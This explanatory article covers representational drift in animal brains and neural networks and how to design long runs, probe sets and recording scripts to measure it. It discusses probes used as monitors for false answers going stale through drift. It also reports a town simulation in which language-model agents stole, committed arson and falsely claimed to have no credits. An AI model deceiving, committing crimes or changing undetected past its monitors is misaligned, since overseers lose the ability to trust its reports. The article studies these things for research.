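# Measuring how internal representations drift when a neural system runs for a long time

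## What representational drift is

Representational drift is a gradual, lasting change in a neural system's internal responses to the same inputs, while its performance on those inputs stays the same. Neuroscientists introduced the term for a puzzling finding in recordings from animal brains, where the cells active during a well-practised task changed from week to week although the animal did the task as well as ever. An artificial neural network that keeps learning after deployment can change in the same way, and something similar happens in language models over long conversations.

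### A small network and a long run

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. For example, a network might have two inputs, three middle units and one output unit. Each middle unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds the products. Its activity, which it passes on, is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2. The first middle unit has weights 2 and 0, so its activity is 2. The second has weights 0 and 0.5, so its activity is 1. The third has weights 1 and −1, which give a sum of −1, so its activity is 0. The output unit adds the three activities and outputs 3.

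The list (2, 1, 0) is the network's representation of that input. In general, a representation is the pattern of activity inside a system when it processes an input, recorded as a vector (an ordered list of numbers). In a large language model, the vector at each layer contains thousands of numbers.

Suppose that training continues and the first and third units eventually exchange their incoming weights. The representation of (1, 2) is now (0, 1, 2). The output is still 3, and it is unchanged for every other input as well, because the output unit gives equal weight to all three activities. The change therefore can't be detected from the outputs alone, but somebody who had learned to read the first unit would now find a 0 where there used to be a 2.

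An exact swap is a contrived case, but large networks have many ways to change like this. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) explains why using two signals, y1 and y2. If the rest of the system uses only their sum, y1 + y2, then their difference, y1 − y2, can change without affecting behaviour. The paper calls the directions of change that don't affect the task the null space. When activity has many more dimensions than the task requires, even random change falls mostly within this space. However, *Representational drift* (Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey, 2022) cites experimental evidence that drift in the brain also occurs in directions that carry information about the task.

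An experimenter must measure a system more than once to detect drift. A run is one uninterrupted period in which the system learns or acts while carrying its state forward. A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state at one point in the run, and the lag between two measurements is how much of the run separates them, measured in training steps, tasks, turns of conversation or days. At every checkpoint the experimenter shows the system the same probe set, a fixed collection of inputs kept out of training, because different inputs could themselves make the recordings differ. Two measurements can differ even when no part of the run separates them. The size of that difference is the test-retest floor, and a change must exceed it to count as evidence of drift.

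### How neuroscientists came to recognise it

According to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, several teams saw shifting responses in the brain about two decades ago, but many of their colleagues attributed the results to error, suspecting, for example, that the electrodes had slipped and were picking up different cells. The doubt was reasonable as long as nobody could follow the same neurons for weeks. Optical imaging made that possible, and the best-known study to use it for this purpose is *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017).

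Experimenters trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. At the start of the stem, a mouse saw either white or black walls. It then ran through a stretch where the walls looked the same on every trial, so it had to carry the cue in mind or in its movements, and at the junction it turned left or right for a reward. Five mice did this for weeks at over 90 per cent accuracy. Nearly every day for about a month, the experimenters imaged their posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps to link what an animal sees to what it does. They matched cells across days by position and neighbourhood and checked each one by eye. The task depended on the posterior parietal cortex, because when the experimenters switched it off during some trials in separate mice, performance fell from about 85 per cent correct to just above chance.

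On any one day, different neurons fired at different places in the maze, and together they covered the whole route. But when Driscoll and colleagues kept the neurons in the order of one day and looked at later days, the sequence disappeared. About 29 per cent of active neurons carried information about the type of trial on a given day, and only about 2 per cent of those did so on every day on which the experimenters could identify them. After about 20 days, a cell with a clear relation to the task was more likely to have lost or changed that relation than to have kept it. The overall statistics of the population, such as the share of cells with a peak of activity, barely changed. Driscoll and colleagues also compared odd with even trials within a single session, which gives something close to a test-retest floor. The change from the first half of a session to the second was small, but already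 larger than the difference between odd and even trials.

The experimenters used decoders of the kind machine-learning researchers call linear probes: simple classifiers that read a concept from a representation by a weighted sum, here "white cue, left turn" as against "black cue, right turn". A new decoder trained each day did about equally well each time, but a decoder trained on one day and applied to later ones did progressively worse as the lag grew. This is the result that matters most for anyone who inspects neural systems. The decoders trained each day were refitted probes, meaning they were trained afresh on the representations of the checkpoint they were tested on. Those reused on later days were frozen probes, fitted at one checkpoint and left unchanged. Realignment makes a frozen probe usable again by mapping the later representations back onto the earlier ones (in the toy network,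 by swapping the first and third numbers back).

The old decoders still performed above chance for days and weeks, and decoders that used more neurons did better. Some information survived because few cells reversed their preference. Most gained or lost a preference for one type of trial, and fewer than 5 per cent switched to the opposite one. A cell that falls silent only removes evidence from the decoder's weighted sum, whereas a cell that switches preference adds evidence for the wrong answer. The result at 20 days is less certain because only two of the five mice contributed to that comparison. The decline over shorter lags is based on four or five mice.

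The mice could have been behaving differently in ways the score did not measure. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each cell's activity from running, position and reward and still found the change in neural activity. However, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, a more recent study of vision, reports that shifts in how animals sample a scene can produce drift-like patterns by themselves.

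### A definition

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in the representations of a task without a change in performance on that task. A task is a group of inputs about which the system has to make decisions. The change must also not be mean-reverting, meaning that it accumulates over time and does not return to an original state. The definition is meant to apply to both brains and artificial networks.

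The activity of layer l in a network can be written as h_l = h_(l−1) · w_l + ε, where h_(l−1) is the activity of the layer below, w_l is the weights between the two layers, and ε is noise that averages to zero. Drift occurs when changes in the weights change h_l while the inputs x and the outputs y stay the same. Three related phenomena each fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

| | Representation of the same inputs | Performance on them | Over time |
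|---|---|---|---|
| Representational drift | Changes | Stays stable | The change accumulates |
| Learning | Changes | Improves | The change lasts |
| Forgetting | Changes | Gets worse | The change lasts |
| Momentary noise | Fluctuates | Need not change | Activity returns to its average |

The condition on performance excludes much of what happens in artificial networks. Training an ordinary network on a second task, without precautions against forgetting, greatly changes its responses to the first task and makes its performance on that task collapse. Van der Veldt and colleagues class this as forgetting, however much the responses change. Drift interests them because it may accompany a healthy balance between memory and plasticity (the ability to keep learning), though they regard it as a by-product of that balance, not its cause.

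The definition requires that the change not revert, which two recordings cannot establish because a temporary fluctuation measured at its peak looks the same as a permanent change. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore advise recording over long periods and at as many time points as possible. They also concede that perfectly constant inputs and outputs, which the definition assumes, are rare in living animals.

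Their wording also differs slightly from their formula, since the wording requires unchanged performance and the formula requires unchanged outputs. Performance can stay the same while outputs change. For example, an image classifier may get 90 pictures out of 100 right at both checkpoints but get a different ten wrong at the second. For most systems of any size, stable performance is the only condition that an experimenter can realistically check, so it is the sensible one to adopt. But whether a change counts as drift then depends on the test used, because performance may have changed on tasks that the test doesn't cover.

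### What neuroscientists still dispute

In April 2023, about 100 neuroscientists met for four days at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia to discuss drift. Before the talks began, they voted on claims about it. Some thought drift was an "unavoidable side effect of ongoing learning", and others thought it was a way of encoding information. Five voted that it was largely a measurement artefact or a product of weak statistics. According to The Transmitter, nobody definitely held that view by the end of the meeting.

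Technical arguments are better evidence that drift is real than a vote at a meeting devoted to drift. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey observe that drift occurs at similar speeds in electrode and optical imaging recordings, although the two methods should damage tissue at different rates, and that its speed can depend on context within the same animal. It is unclear how general drift is. Face-selective neurons in monkeys have kept their responses for up to a year, and bats on fixed flight routes show very stable spatial activity, while the mouse hippocampus, a region central to memory and navigation, changes a great deal. The function of drift, if it has one, is also unknown. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, markedly reduced drift in mice by inhibiting one group of upstream cells, which suggests that other circuits control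 at least some of it.

Researchers disagree most sharply about the concept itself. David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health complained to The Transmitter that people who study fundamentally different systems gather under the phrase "representational drift" and then talk past each other. He thinks brains adapt all the time, so it is odd to treat constancy as the default and name every departure from it. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey use the phrase but have reservations about both words. "Representation" suggests an internal map of the world, but a mouse that turns right at a signal needs only some activity that ends in a right turn. "Drift" has a particular meaning in physics, distinct from diffusion, and it is not settled which of the two the brain data resemble.

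How much drift there is depends partly on what one counts as the representation. In *Statistical learning and representational drift*, Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel review evidence that single neurons change their responses while the similarities between whole patterns of activity persist. Both happened in the toy network, where the swap completely changed two of the three units but left the distance between the representations of any two inputs exactly the same. Researchers measuring drift therefore have to specify whether they are tracking the responses of single units or the similarities between patterns. There is little reason to leave this vague in an artificial network, where the experimenter can record every unit.

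### Weights, context and memory

The mouse experiments studied change in only one thing, the brain. At least three things can change while an AI system runs, and each needs its own name.

The weights may change because the system is still in training or its developer updates it from time to time. The definition above describes this case, and in the strict sense "representational drift" refers only to it.

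Most language models in use have fixed weights. During a conversation, the context changes. This is the text the model processes when it produces its next words, such as instructions, earlier questions, its own earlier answers and documents. If a user asks the same question at the start of a conversation and again after two hundred turns, the model's representation of the question may well differ, because the model processes it together with everything that came before. People often call this drift too. The usage is loose, because in the formula of van der Veldt and colleagues the weights change and the inputs stay the same, whereas here the weights are fixed and the full input changes, even if the question does not. Removing the earlier turns restores the original representation, apart from small numerical differences. A better name is in-context shift, which means a change in a fixed-weight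 model's representation of the same question, caused by what its context now contains.

Stored memory also produces in-context shift, although its effects can outlast a single context, as drift does. An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, may write notes to a file or database and look them up days later in a new conversation. A note affects the model's representations only when the agent retrieves it and places it in the context, and deleting the note removes the effect. The shift can recur in session after session for as long as the note is stored. Drift in the strict sense becomes possible only if the developer later trains the model on the notes, which changes its weights.

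### Values, and the age of an inspection

Much of the interest in representational drift comes from a worry about values. A system's values here are testable tendencies in its choices, such as which of two outcomes it favours and what it refuses to do, that stay stable when the wording or setting varies. Value drift is a lasting change over a run in what the system favours or refuses on such tests. This definition leaves open whether the system cares about anything.

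Representational drift and value drift can occur separately, as the toy network shows. The swap moved the representation from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2), a distance of about 2.8, without changing any output. If instead only the third unit's activity had risen, from 0 to 0.5, the representation would have moved just 0.5, but the output would have gone from 3 to 3.5. If the system refuses a request whenever the output is above 3.2, only the smaller movement changes its decision. Stable performance is always measured on some particular test, so a system can keep its score on coding problems while its choices about what to refuse change.

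This becomes a practical problem whenever people inspect a system at one point in a run and rely on the result later. Suppose a developer fits a linear probe before release to detect when a model is giving an answer that it represents as false. The probe works, so the developer keeps it as a monitor while the model continues to learn. Months later, the probe may have lost its accuracy even though the model behaves as it did before, just as the decoders of Driscoll and colleagues lost accuracy while the mice kept turning the correct way. Or the model's choices may have changed while the probe's readings look much as they did at release. From the readings alone, the people watching the monitor could not tell that anything had changed in either case.

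## Designing the long run

To find out how quickly an inspection of a system goes out of date, an experimenter has to run the system for a long time and measure it along the way. Before starting, the experimenter must decide what may change during the run, how long the run will last, what to compare it with, and when to save checkpoints. A poor decision can leave a result with several possible explanations, and later analysis can't recover data that wasn't recorded.

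### What may change

In the simplest design, the experimenter trains a network until it masters one task and then keeps training it on the same material. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a small network to predict what an agent moving down a corridor would see next, and continued long after the error had levelled off. The natural unit of time is the training step, which is one update of the weights. The count should start when performance levels off, because earlier changes may simply be learning. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) accordingly defines drift as long-term change after that point. This design tests whether further training on familiar material changes the representations, but not how new material affects them, which matters because a deployed system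 meets new material all the time.

One way to create a long run is to train a network on a sequence of tasks. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image classifiers on 20 tasks of five image classes each. They also trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them from moment to moment, on 18 short cognitive tasks. After every task, they saved a checkpoint and showed the network a probe set from the first task. This design measures time in tasks, so a longer lag between two measurements means more new learning between them. It can show whether old representations drift while the network retains old skills.

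Tasks are an uneven measure of run length, however. Si and Qin ended each task when the network stopped improving, so two networks ten tasks into the run may have had different numbers of weight updates, and it helps to log both tasks and updates. They also did not vary the order of the tasks, so a large change after the seventh task could come from its content or its place in the sequence. At test time they restricted the classifier's answers to the five classes of the relevant task, an aid that a deployed system seldom has.

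Si and Qin did remove one less obvious source of change, the running averages that many image networks collect during training and use to rescale their activity. These averages shift whenever the images do, which alters the representations even where the learned weights stay the same. Si and Qin instead used a form of rescaling that starts afresh with each image.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Run length is usually measured in environment steps, each consisting of one action and its consequence, and can reach hundreds of millions of steps. This design includes a feedback loop that a fixed sequence of tasks leaves out. The system's behaviour determines what it sees next, and what it sees changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Because of this loop, the experimenter can't use recordings made during ordinary operation to separate a changed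 representation from changed experience, and needs a probe set of recorded observations instead.

When a language model with fixed weights holds a long conversation, only the context changes. The experimenter should count both turns and tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), because one turn may contain three words and the next a whole contract. A checkpoint here is a saved transcript. The experimenter puts the probe question to a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, so that the measurements don't become part of the context. This design can measure how far a conversation moves the model's representation of a question, but it can't measure drift in the strict sense. One conversation alone also can't separate the effect of what people said from the effect of length, but the experimenter can do so by comparing it with a second conversation of equal length on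 a neutral subject.

When an agent writes its own memory, experimenters need to count sessions and memory writes as well as days. Of two agents that are both a week old, one may have written ten notes and the other ten thousand. Van der Veldt and colleagues report that representations in the hippocampus change with the passage of time, and change faster when animals regularly revisit the same environment. The passage of time alone doesn't change an idle agent with fixed weights in this way. A long run can show whether a change outlasts the conversation that caused it. The experimenter has to keep the model version fixed, because if the provider replaces the underlying model halfway through, the effect of the notes can't be separated from the effect of the new model.

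### How long to run

McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, give a clear example of something a shorter run would have missed. They trained a simulated ant-like robot to run, and every 20 million steps they drew a new value for the friction of the ground, anywhere from 0.02 to 2.0. The run lasted 400 million steps, or 20 friction settings. Because 2,048 copies of the simulation ran in parallel, each copy took only about 195,000 steps. They were testing a training method that regularly pulls the least useful units part of the way back towards their starting weights. They compared it with Adam, a standard rule for updating weights, and with four other methods for keeping a network able to learn. They ran each method with 15 random seeds, which are numbers that fix a run's chance elements, such as its starting weights.

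They tracked the share of nearly inactive units, defined as those with average activity less than a tenth of their layer's average. Under Adam and several of the other methods, this share rose steadily, then faster after roughly 200 to 300 million steps. The robot's rewards fell over the same period. Under Adam, the typical reward peaked at 8,034 and finished at −1,921. Under the new method, it peaked at 8,380 and finished at 7,494, and the share of inactive units stayed almost flat. An experimenter who stopped at 200 million steps would have seen the slow rise but missed the acceleration.

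This is an example of collapse, not representational drift, since performance did not stay stable. The inactivity figures were also measured on the data the robot was training on at the time. A fallen robot receives different inputs from a running one, so some of the late rise may reflect that difference. But the implication for run length also applies to drift: a slow internal change can go on for half a run before its pace or consequences change.

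The figure of 200 to 300 million doesn't carry over to other systems, or even to other settings of this one. When McCutcheon and colleagues let the robot gather more experience between updates, units became inactive later and the collapse came later. They attribute this to less noisy estimates of how to change the weights. Part of the delay may also come from counting time in steps rather than updates. At their main setting, the robot gathered 196,608 steps of experience before each round of updates, so the whole run of 400 million steps contained about 2,000 rounds. With larger batches, the same number of steps contains fewer rounds.

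A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee that a run will reveal problems either. In another of their experiments, a network learned 200 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and every method except Adam performed well because the tasks were easy. Runs of 2 million steps on single robot-arm tasks were too short to seriously degrade Adam's performance.

Ratzon and colleagues found a similar problem of timescale in networks that did keep their performance. After learning the task, their network entered a second phase in which fewer and fewer units stayed active. This phase was orders of magnitude slower than the initial learning, and its length also varied by orders of magnitude with the amount of noise in the weight updates. In a third phase, the share of active units stayed steady while individual units kept changing. They suspect that most animal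 experiments have recorded only this last phase, because the animals had practised for so long before the first recording.

No general rule gives the right run length in advance. A sensible procedure is to use a pilot run to measure how long the system takes to master its task, plan a main run many times longer, and treat a flat curve as evidence only about the period it covers. This is practical for small networks, since one seed of the 400-million-step run took about an hour on a single graphics card.

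### What to compare the run with

A run of the right length can show that representations drifted, but not why. To find the cause, the experimenter needs comparison arms, which are more runs or copies that each differ from the main run in one respect.

| Comparison arm | What the experimenter does | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | Measures a copy that no longer learns at every checkpoint | The recording equipment or software changed |
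| No new material | Trains for the same number of updates on old material only | Further training alone causes the change |
| Restart | Reloads an earlier checkpoint and repeats the rest with the material in a different order | A chance event late in the run caused the change |
| Several seeds | Repeats the whole run from different starting weights | The change is peculiar to one network |

Repeated measurements of the frozen copy also give the test-retest floor. For a conversation, the equivalent of the frozen copy is the same model with an empty context. Freezing only part of a network can also be informative. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* compares a network that keeps learning with one whose output weights stay fixed while its inner weights drift randomly. The first continues to do well on new examples, while the second gets much worse. But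 the second network differs from the first in two ways: its output weights are fixed, and it has no learning signal to constrain its inner weights. A third arm would be needed to tell which difference causes the decline.

The arm without new material matters because new material might either speed up drift or slow it down. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite modelling work in which learning additional tasks sped up the drift of earlier representations, and an experiment in which exposing mice to new environments slowed it down. When Ratzon and colleagues removed all the noise from ordinary gradient descent, their artificial network stopped changing once it had learned the task. In that setting, longer training did not produce drift without noise.

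A comparison can also fail because its arms differ in too many ways. Si and Qin included an arm in which a strong penalty kept the weights that mattered for earlier tasks close to their old values. The representations hardly moved, but the network also learned the later tasks badly, so they use this arm as a reference point for near-frozen representations and not as a fair competitor. They acknowledge that they did not match their other training methods either, whether for retention of old tasks, success on new ones or total movement of the weights.

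An experiment that tests whether the system can still learn should include a newly initialised network for comparison. Otherwise, a poor score on the twentieth task might only mean that the task is hard. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta et al., 2025) defines loss of plasticity as a network's inability, after some period of training, to acquire new information as effectively as a fresh network of the same architecture.

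One or two seeds are rarely enough. Under Shrink & Perturb, one of the methods that McCutcheon and colleagues tested, the typical final reward was −341, but the middle half of the 15 seeds ranged from about −2,000 to about 7,500, so a single run could have looked like a complete failure or a near-complete success. They also tuned each method on different seeds from those used for the main results, so they could not pick settings that happened to suit the final runs. Si and Qin trained ten networks per condition. Repeating runs of large models takes a lot of compute, so shared collections of runs help. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes.

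Restarting from a checkpoint takes less compute than repeating the whole run because it reuses everything up to that point. If the same change appears again with the material in a new order, it probably didn't depend on the original order. Runs with different seeds test the broader claim that networks with different histories from the beginning will change in the same way. Restarting an agent with memory requires copies of both the model and the memory, and anything the agent read from the live internet has to be replayed from a recording.

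### Checkpoints and stopping rules

Networks usually change fastest at the start, so early checkpoints should be close together. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000. This doubling schedule covers the early period well and takes little storage, but half of the recorded training lies between the last two checkpoints. On a similar schedule ending at 400 million steps, the robot's last two checkpoints would fall at 200 and 400 million, and no checkpoint would record the acceleration, which happens entirely between them.

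A schedule for studying drift should therefore change from doubling intervals to even spacing once performance is stable. Even spacing also gives repeated measurements of every lag except the longest. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints contain 19 pairs one interval apart, which the experimenter can average, but only one pair 19 intervals apart, so the estimate for the longest lag is the least reliable in each network.

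Checkpoints shouldn't always be spaced to match the tasks. Checkpoints at the end of every task, as in Si and Qin's design, give comparable measurements because the system is at the same stage each time. But they miss any change that appears during a task and disappears before its end. A few extra checkpoints in the middle of tasks would reveal such changes.

The experimenter should decide in advance when to stop. Ending the run when the curve looks interesting can make a temporary fluctuation look like the result. Si and Qin ended training on an image task when the error on held-out images had not improved for ten passes through the training data, or after 60 passes at most, and then restored the weights from the best pass. They stopped training the recurrent networks after 5,000 updates or when improvement had stayed below 0.001 for 500 updates in a row. These rules depend on performance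 and not on the representations, so they can't favour a particular finding about drift.

Definitions of events need the same care. McCutcheon and colleagues counted a collapse when the reward fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least 4 million steps. The second condition excludes brief dips. When they lowered the threshold to 4,000, their method still had no collapses, while Adam and each method that fully resets selected units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. At 10,000, two of those reset methods, ReDo and ReGraMa, had none either. That result means little, because the typical peak under ReDo was 6,459 and the reward can't fall much below −2,000, so a typical run couldn't fall by 10,000. It is better to check before the run that the reward can fall far enough to meet the threshold.

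### Two cautionary cases

Subramanian (2026), in *Representation Stability in a Minimal Continual Learning Agent*, ran a simple agent eight times, giving it more text each time. The agent has no neural network. Its internal state is a vector of counts for each word it has read, scaled to a standard length. After each run, Subramanian compared the new state with the previous one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity rose from 0.94 on the second run to 0.99 on the fourth. It fell to 0.90 on the fifth, when Subramanian introduced a document on an unrelated subject, then rose to 0.998 by the eighth. Subramanian interprets this as early plasticity followed by stability, controlled adaptation and recovery.

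The size of each addition relative to the total explains much of the pattern. Most runs added about 35 words, which is a large addition to a total of 48 words but a small one to a total of 464, so the similarity tends to rise whatever else happens. The unrelated document added 240 words, more than all the earlier texts together, so the drop could come from its subject, its length or both. An equally long document on the familiar subject would have helped to separate these effects.

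The evidence of recovery is also weaker than it looks, because comparing only successive states can't show whether the agent returned to an earlier one. After ten changes in the same direction, each with a similarity of 0.99, the first and last states have a similarity of only 0.15. Comparing every state with the first would have revealed such drift. The agent also performs no task, so the condition that performance stays stable can't be applied.

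*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a far more elaborate simulation from Emergence AI, placed ten language-model agents in each of five identical towns for 15 days. The agents could trade, vote, steal and commit arson, and they kept a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. All ten Claude agents survived, with no recorded crimes. All ten Gemini agents also survived, but crimes mounted. The Grok agents were all gone within four days. None of the GPT-5-mini agents lasted to the end, and none ever voted. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

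Akkil and colleagues ran every configuration "several times", without giving the number, and report that the broad outcome was the same each time. But their figures come from one representative run per town, so readers can't compare the differences between towns with the differences between repetitions. They logged every action, conversation, vote and memory write, but don't describe recording the models' internal activity, so the runs provide evidence about long-run behaviour but not about representations.

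The length of a run in days is also hard to interpret. Akkil and colleagues describe the 15 days as real time in one place and as simulated time in another. The amount of activity in the same number of days varied widely too. In the mixed town, two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in total, while three Grok agents took 2,277.

This affects one of the main findings, that Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the surrounding population restrained them. But the first figure covers at most four days, and the second is based on ten violations, nine of them by one agent. A fairer test would compare the same number of actions per agent over several repetitions.

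The choice of outcome measure mattered too. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent claimed to have no credits left while the ledger showed that it had some. An experimenter who tracked only crimes would have seen stable conduct for 15 days. The logs alone also cannot show how much an agent's later behaviour depended on its stored notes. To find out, the experimenter could restart a town from a saved state twice, once with the notes and once with them erased.

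## Building the probe set and the probe script

The probe set and the recording method have to stay the same throughout the run, because a change in either can look like drift. The experimenter should therefore settle both before the run starts.

### Choosing the inputs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model still represents true and false statements differently as it learns from medical documents. The probe set might contain 100 statements about medicine and 100 about unrelated subjects such as geography, with half of each group true and half false. Wording each statement in five ways gives 1,000 inputs.

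The true and false statements should be alike in everything except their truth. If the true ones were longer on average, a linear probe could succeed by detecting length. Randomising the material helps break such accidental links. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how language models retrieve information from their context, each prompt placed 20 objects in lettered boxes. The objects changed places between prompts, so a probe for the object in a box couldn't succeed by detecting the box's place in the list. The experimenters also drew new prompts and refitted the probes eight times to see how much the accuracy depended on the choice of prompts. In a drift study the inputs have to stay fixed, but the experimenter can draw several sets at the start, use all of them at every checkpoint, and see whether they give similar results.

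Using several wordings also protects against mistaking a change in the model's response to one phrase for a change in how it represents the concept. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists suitable templates, such as "Please answer the following question" and "Could you provide a response to the following question". The set of wordings should stay identical at every checkpoint, down to the punctuation. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard and found that the vector at the altered token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees in three models. The effect fell below 15 per cent of that size within about ten tokens, so an edit right next to the recorded token matters most. When they changed a final question mark to a slash, the vector one token later rotated by 26 degrees, compared with about 35 degrees between the vectors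 of two entirely different prompts.

The statements about geography are the neutral items. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, but that this happens mainly to information the conversation deals with. Generic information mostly keeps its representation. A developer who tested only medical statements couldn't tell whether the model had changed how it represents truth in general or only how it represents medicine. A developer who tested only geography might miss the change.

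The probe set also has to stay out of everything the system learns from, including the training data, any replay store (old examples that the system rehearses so as not to forget them) and an agent's memory. If probe items leak into training, the system may come to represent them as memorised sentences, and the measured change would apply only to those sentences. The experimenter can search each new batch of training text for exact and near copies, and keep the probe file where the agent's tools can't reach it. Holding back a few dozen items until the end of the run is also sensible. If the items used throughout the run have moved much more than comparable reserved items, a leak is a likely reason. The experimenter has to keep the early checkpoints for this check, because the reserved items need a starting measurement too.

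### The script

The following pseudocode records one checkpoint and compares it with a reference. It assumes a model with at least 30 layers.

```
record(checkpoint):
    model = load_weights(checkpoint)
    switch model to evaluation mode
    switch off weight updates, memory writes and tools
    set random seed to 42
    for each batch of 8 inputs in probe_set, in fixed order:
        tokens   = apply_template(batch)
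        activity = run model on tokens, keeping layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30
        for each input i in batch:
            p = index of the last token of i's own text
            for each kept layer L:
                vectors[i, L] = activity[L][i, p]
    stop with an error if vectors contain invalid numbers
    save vectors and tokens, together with:
        training step, checksums of weights and probe set,
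        number format, batch size, hardware, software versions
    return vectors

reference = record(first checkpoint after performance levels off)
current   = record(later checkpoint)
for each input i and layer L:
    print length(current[i,L] - reference[i,L]) / length(reference[i,L])
```

Evaluation mode switches off dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, and stops the running averages discussed earlier from updating. With weight updates, memory writes and tools off as well, the measurement can't change the system. The script should run separately from the training program. If it drew random numbers inside that program, training would get different random numbers afterwards, so measuring would alter the run.

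The template is the text that a chat model's software wraps around each message. Some templates insert the current date, so the same question can produce different tokens on different days. Saving the tokens makes these changes easy to find. The checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, show whether the weights or the probe set have changed.

A language model produces a vector at every token, and the choice of which vector to probe affects the result. Chat templates usually add the same few tokens after every message, so the last token of the full prompt may be a line break that is identical for all inputs. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a probe that distinguished short-term from long-term choices was about 93 per cent accurate at such a line break and 99.2 per cent accurate at the last token of the choice, though this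 result covers only one concept in one model. A position inside the template has the advantage that its token is always the same and is further from accidental edits. The script can record the vectors at both positions with little extra effort.

The last lines of the script compute a relative distance, the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. When the toy network's first and third units swapped, the relative distance was about 1.26. Anyone with the saved vectors can later compute other measures of movement between any two checkpoints.

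The vectors take up little room. For 200 checkpoints, 1,000 inputs, 6 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each, the total is

200 × 1,000 × 6 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 9.8 GB.

Recording the second token position doubles the storage needed, and recording every token of 100-token prompts would take about 980 GB. The weights take even more space. A model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes 16 GB per checkpoint, or 3.2 TB for all 200. If that is too much to store, experimenters can record the vectors during the run and keep only some of the full checkpoints, but they can then take new measurements only from the checkpoints they kept.

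The 2-byte format float16 is unsuitable because it can't hold numbers above 65,504. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the language model Gemma-3-4B in float16 and got only invalid numbers from the middle layers onwards. The 2-byte alternative, bfloat16, covers a far wider range but keeps fewer digits.

### The test-retest floor

To find the noise floor, the experimenter runs the script twice on one checkpoint and compares the two sets of vectors as if they came from different points in the run. On the same machine, with the same seed and the same batches, the difference should be zero or close to it. If it isn't, there is probably a bug, such as dropout left on.

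However, repeating the recording exactly is too lenient a test for a run of several months, because the graphics cards, software or batch size may change. The second recording should therefore include the changes that are likely in the real run.

Batch size matters because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.01. Graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and so produce slightly different vectors for the same input.

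Khatri measured how much batch size matters in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 inputs. The table shows the effects of changing only the batch size. The distances are for Llama-3.1-8B only, and the other columns pool the models that worked in each format.

| Number format | Typical relative distance at the end of the prompt | First generated token differs | Texts differ by the 20th token |
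|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.013 | 2.1% of inputs | 25% of inputs |
| float16 | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 (4 bytes) | 0 | None | None |

The zero difference in float32 isn't guaranteed on other setups. Gemma showed differences of about 0.0000005 on a different graphics card. Servers also often use batches much larger than 16, which Khatri did not test.

The last two columns show why to record at the prompt, before the model generates anything. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model generates, and every later word is then based on a different text. Khatri trained probes to classify sentiment and spam, then compared their classifications of the same inputs across pairs of recordings that differed in batch size, number format or both. At the prompt, 0.076 per cent of classifications changed. At the 20th generated token, 2.8 per cent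 changed overall, and 12.9 per cent changed among inputs whose texts had diverged. An experimenter who needs to measure a model's response to answers can write the answers in advance and feed the same text to every checkpoint.

Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average at the 20th token because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. The floor should therefore be computed by comparing the recordings input by input, separately for each measure. Under bfloat16, a score for the overall arrangement of the vectors stayed at 0.995 or higher out of 1, while the overlap between a vector's ten nearest neighbours in the two recordings was 0.95. A neighbour overlap of 0.95 between two checkpoints would therefore not be evidence of drift, but an overall score of 0.95 might be.

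Khatri's results also suggest a way to tell rounding noise from drift. The distance between batch sizes 4 and 16 was about the same as between 4 and 8 or between 8 and 16, so each setting behaved like an independent draw of noise, which doesn't accumulate. If the distance between checkpoints stays about the same at every lag, noise may well explain it. Drift that accumulates should produce larger distances at longer lags, at least at first.

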